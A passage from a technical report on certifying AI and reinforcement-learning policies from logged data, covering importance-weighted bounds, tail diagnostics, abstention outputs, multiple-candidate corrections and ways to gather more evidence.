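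A certificate can sometimes report confidence even when the log is missing some of the target policy's actions. If scores are at most 1, it can still certify an average score of at least 0.7 as long as the missing actions make up less than 30% of the target policy's behaviour. If they make up more, no log from the logging policy, however long, can show that the system meets this requirement. The log might still show a violation if the system fails often enough on the actions that were logged.

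### The running example against a requirement of 0.7

The table applies the procedure to typical logs of 10,000 episodes with δ = 0.05. The plan uses the generalised binomial bound for L and capped weighted failures for U.

| T | L | U | Verdict for q = 0.7 | L from capped returns instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.95 | requirement met | 0.68 |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.95 | no confidence | 0.53 |
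| 3 | 0.52 | 0.96 | no confidence | 0.36 |

At T = 1 the verdict depends on the method. If the plan had named the capped bound, the result would have been 0.68 and the evaluator would have had to report no confidence. Switching to the higher bound after seeing this would mean choosing a method by its result. The evaluator could have planned to compute both bounds, each at δ/2, and keep the higher one, and the system would then have passed.

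At T = 3, the capped bound of 0.36 is a valid certificate, with 95% confidence, that the system succeeds at least 36% of the time. This would satisfy a requirement of 0.3, but it doesn't show whether the system meets a requirement of 0.7, because the log is compatible with success rates above and below 0.7.

The requirement should reflect how much failure is acceptable. The log contains no information about that, so this result is no reason to lower the requirement to 0.35. Lowering it wouldn't invalidate the statement "V is at least 0.36", because the guarantee applies to L regardless of the requirement.

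The formula of Thomas and colleagues for the confidence that V reaches q returns zero when the average of the capped data is below q. With a cap of 50 at T = 1, the confidence in a success rate of 0.7 is about 91%. At T = 2 and T = 3 it is zero, because the best caps leave averages of 0.64 and 0.43. The system's true success rate is 0.85 in both cases, so zero confidence doesn't mean that the system is certain to miss 0.7.

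### What tail diagnostics can detect

Evaluators often check the weights before trusting an estimate. Three simple measures are the effective sample size, the largest weight's share of the total, and the average weight, which should be close to 1. The table shows them for several logs from the running example.

| Log of 10,000 episodes | Effective sample size | Largest weight's share | Average weight |
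|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1, typical | 396 | 0.5% | 1.00 |
| T = 2, one episode with two B actions | 16 | 25% | 1.00 |
| T = 2, no such episode (37% of logs) | 443 | 0.3% | 0.75 |
| T = 3, three episodes with two B actions | 16 | 14% | 0.88 |
| T = 3, no episode with more than one B (5% of logs) | 521 | 0.3% | 0.50 |

A low **effective sample size** shows that an estimate depends on few records, but there is no natural cut-off. Kuzborskij and colleagues considered 655 out of 10,000 enough for a reasonable estimate, though none of their guaranteed bounds was tight in that test. The effective sample size can sensibly be compared with the number of direct runs the same decision would need. By Hoeffding's inequality, certifying a success rate of at least 70% for a system that succeeds 85% of the time takes about 67 runs, so an effective sample size of 16 is a clear warning.

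The largest weight's share of the total weight shows how much one record can affect the estimate. In a self-normalised estimate, changing the score of a record with 25% of the weight from success to failure lowers the result by 0.25. If the largest share exceeds the distance between the estimate and the requirement, changing one record's score can change whether the estimate meets the requirement.

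Both measures look best when the important records are missing. At T = 2, a log with no two-B episodes has a larger effective sample size than a typical log at T = 1, even though two-B episodes make up a quarter of the target policy's behaviour. The average weight reveals this gap, but it can also mislead. At T = 3, a log with four two-B episodes and no triple-B episodes has an average weight of about 1.005, although triple-B episodes make up an eighth of the target policy's behaviour.

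A more elaborate diagnostic fits a generalised Pareto distribution to the largest weights. Its shape parameter, k, is the reciprocal of the tail index, so a larger k means a heavier tail. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) gives these guidelines:

| k | Meaning |
|---|---|
| below 1/3 | The average approaches a normal distribution quickly, and plain reweighting is very stable. |
| 1/3 to 1/2 | The variance is finite, but the error of plain reweighting grows considerably as k approaches 1/2. |
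| 1/2 to 0.7 | The variance is infinite, but estimates with smoothed weights still converge at a useful rate. |
| above 0.7 | Convergence is too slow to be practical, and error estimates are unreliable. |

Smaller samples need a stricter limit. *Approximating Bayesian leave-one-group-out cross-validation* (2026) sets the limit at min(1 − 1/log₁₀(n), 0.7). This is 0.5 for 100 records, 0.67 for 1,000 and 0.7 for more than about 2,200.

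In the earlier drug-dose example, suppose both policies draw doses from normal distributions with the same mean, and the target policy's variance is v times the logging policy's. The true k is then 1 − 1/v for v above 1. A variance ratio of 1.5 gives k = 1/3, a ratio of 2 gives 1/2, and a ratio of about 3.3 gives 0.7. The tail indices that Landesberg and Narayan measured on language models correspond to k between 1.8 and 7.7, far above the limit of 0.7.

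The fit is less meaningful when the weights take only a few values, as in the running example.

No diagnostic based on the log can prove that the tail is harmless, because the dangerous records may be absent from the log. Bahadur and Savage's theorem holds for the same reason. Suppose a behaviour occurs once in 200,000 episodes under the logging policy but in 5% of episodes under the target policy. About 95% of logs with 10,000 episodes contain no example of it. In those logs, the effective sample size, the largest share and k are the same as if the behaviour didn't exist. The average weight drops only to about 0.95, which is within the normal variation at T = 1. If the behaviour always caused harm, the target policy would cause harm in at least 5% of episodes.

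Issuing a certificate only when a diagnostic passes can select the worst logs. Suppose an evaluator at T = 3 applies Student's t upper bound to the weighted failures, but only if the effective sample size is at least 400. A log passes this check only if none of its episodes contains more than one B. In those logs the bound on the failure rate is about 0.09, but the true rate is 0.15, so nearly every certificate issued would be false.

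A bad reading isn't conclusive either. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025), which uses k to check approximations in Bayesian statistics, notes that a large value doesn't necessarily make an approximation useless. The capped certificate of 0.36 is valid at T = 3, although a typical log has an effective sample size of only about 16. A bad reading is a good reason to stop if the method relies on a variance estimate or a normal approximation, but it mainly predicts a loose bound if the method only needs non-negative returns.

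### Existing systems that abstain

Several published methods already include such an output. The policy-improvement algorithm of Thomas and colleagues uses a fifth of the data to search for a better policy, tests one candidate on the rest, and returns "No Solution Found" if the candidate fails. In the mountain-car task, the version with a guaranteed bound never changed the policy with only 50 trajectories but found improvements with 900.

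*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) describes algorithms that limit the probability that a policy's total cost exceeds a threshold. The first returns "unresolved" if no policy passes its safety test. In a simulated power network with 1,500 samples for each combination of state and action, it returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials. A comparison method that limited the expected cost returned none at any tested size up to 10,000. The second algorithm tests its candidate policy on fresh episodes and returns "unresolved" if the estimated risk is too close to the limit. For one constraint, 95% confidence and a safety margin of 0.05, the paper's formula requires about 2,950 fresh episodes.

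Baheri and Wei apply the same idea to individual actions. Their method assumes the worst about actions with too little data and forbids actions until the remaining risk is within the limit. In the extreme case, the agent is only allowed to stop and hand over to a person, which they call "safe and useless". Abstaining on single actions can be much less restrictive than rejecting a whole system. In their file-system test, a simple rule that blocked anything seen fewer than ten times forbade 80.2% of the possible combinations of situation and action, while their method forbade about 4%.

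*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) considers agents that repeatedly test changes to themselves on the same benchmark. One of its lower bounds on improvement uses the tasks where the old and new versions get different results. If the data don't show that the new version wins more than half of these tasks, the bound is minus infinity, which is always true and can't be mistaken for a small improvement.

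Haroon and Fleming point out a limit that applies to all such systems. Their guarantee keeps the probability of issuing a false certificate to at most δ, but more than a share δ of the certificates issued may be false. On one task, the method issued certificates in fewer than 1% of repeated draws, and every one was false. They suggest bounding the share of issued certificates that are false by dividing δ by the probability of issuing one. With δ = 0.05 and certificates issued in 10% of cases, up to half of them could be false. Results from a procedure that usually abstains should therefore include its abstention rate.

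### Many candidates and many methods

Selective reporting can turn "no confidence" into a false pass. Suppose a developer tests 20 inadequate systems, each with a 5% chance of passing by mistake. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%.

The simplest correction is to divide δ by the number of candidates. At T = 1, Catoni's estimator gives a lower bound of 0.74 for a single system. With 20 candidates, δ is 0.0025 for each and the bound falls to 0.69, below the requirement of 0.7. The generalised binomial bound is still 0.72 at δ = 0.001, so it could support a pass with up to 50 candidates. If the evaluator also keeps the best of three methods, the divisor is three times the number of candidates.

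Holding out data is often better than dividing δ among the candidates. If the evaluator uses a fifth of the log to pick one candidate and tests it on the remaining 8,000 episodes, Catoni's bound is about 0.73. The smaller test sample widens the margin by 12% however many candidates there are, while dividing δ widens it by 17% with three candidates and 41% with 20. But the evaluator may pick a poor candidate because the selection sample is small, and can't then test the runner-up on the same test data at the full δ.

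Both corrections assume that the candidates don't depend on the test results. Developers often break this condition by adjusting a system after a disappointing result and testing it again. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, requires fresh data for every revised candidate and divides the error probability δ over an unlimited sequence of tests. If we ignore the part reserved for grader errors, the j-th candidate's share is 6δ/(π²j²), and j never resets, even after a rejection. For δ = 0.05, the first three candidates get 0.030, 0.0076 and 0.0034, and the tenth gets 0.0003.

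### The cost of abstaining and how people could abuse it

Abstaining can keep a worse system in use. In Lonkar's simulation, half of the proposed changes were beneficial, with true improvements well above the required level. With 5,000 records per test, the procedure accepted only 53–76% of the beneficial changes, depending on the grader's bias. With 20,000, it accepted all of them. A simpler procedure that ignored grader errors accepted every beneficial change even with 5,000 records. But when the grader was strongly biased, this procedure also accepted at least one harmful change in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated campaigns.

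Approximate methods can require less data. In the policy-improvement tests of Thomas and colleagues, bootstrap bounds supported changes with as few as 50 trajectories, and in mountain car, fewer than 0.6% of the policies that any version declared safe were worse than the baseline. This is a reasonable argument for using bootstrap bounds when mistakes do little harm and can be reversed, but a much weaker one for using them in safety certificates, because approximate bounds on weighted failures can be wrong in most logs.

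The verdict also doesn't have to determine the decision. An organisation may have good reasons to release a system without a certificate, for example if the old system is clearly dangerous. It should then say that it is accepting an unknown risk, and not call the system certified. Lonkar's procedure keeps the old system after either a rejection or an inconclusive result, but records the two separately because they have different implications for later development.

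A developer who expects a bad result could keep a short log or fail to record probabilities, hoping for "no confidence" instead of "violated". This helps the developer only if "no confidence" has milder consequences, so a release rule should require a positive result. In *Bounded Loops* (2026), software that checks an AI agent's work may report that it could not form an opinion only if someone called it incorrectly or a reference file is missing or unreadable. Empty or malformed work from the agent counts as a rejection. A similar rule for certificates could treat missing records as a failure to meet the release conditions if the developer was responsible for keeping them, while still reporting that the system's performance is unknown.

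An evaluator can abuse the no-confidence output too, since an evaluator who always reports no confidence never issues a false certificate. The first step of the procedure helps expose this by estimating how likely a good system is to pass. If that chance was 95% and the evaluator still reports no confidence, the reason should be specific and easy to check.

### Data that could settle the question

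Collecting more records from the same logging policy is often the least efficient remedy, though it is the most obvious. If the evaluator uses E[w²] as the variance bound, Catoni's estimator needs about 170,000 episodes to certify 0.7 at T = 2 and 4.3 million at T = 3. The best bet in hindsight needs about 75,000 at T = 2 and roughly a million at T = 3.

A small change in the logging policy can help far more. If the policy took B 10% of the time instead of 1%, the second moment at T = 3 would fall from 16,103 to 21.4, and Catoni's estimator would need only about 5,700 new episodes. But the policy would have to take B more often before anyone has certified that this is safe.

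A staged release can reduce this risk. From the existing log of 10,000 three-step episodes, Catoni's estimator can certify a success rate of about 0.79 for an intermediate policy that takes B 10% of the time. The organisation could release this policy, collect 5,700 episodes and then certify the original target policy. Each certificate can be wrong with probability δ, so the evaluator should divide δ between them if both have to hold. Thomas and colleagues use similar mixtures of old and new policies, though mainly to avoid choosing candidates that only look good in a small sample.

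Testing the target policy directly is the most informative option if it can be done safely, for example in a sandbox or under close supervision. About 67 runs are enough for a requirement of 0.7, whatever T is. Running AI agents can still be expensive. Bhardwaj estimates that 100 runs in each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000–75,000, at $5–15 per run. A sequential test, which stops as soon as the evidence is sufficient, can roughly halve the average number of runs.

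If the evaluator adds data of any kind, the plan has to allow for a second analysis. Lonkar permits extra sampling only if the original plan included it or the method remains valid when the data are analyzed repeatedly. One simple option is to reserve part of δ for a second log.

Sometimes collecting more of the same kind of data cannot help. Haroon and Fleming prove that if every possible selection from their data contains more than the permitted share of unsafe episodes, the chance of issuing a certificate stays at or below δ however many labels they collect. Likewise, if the logging policy in the running example had always taken A, only new evidence about B could show whether a requirement of 0.7 is met.
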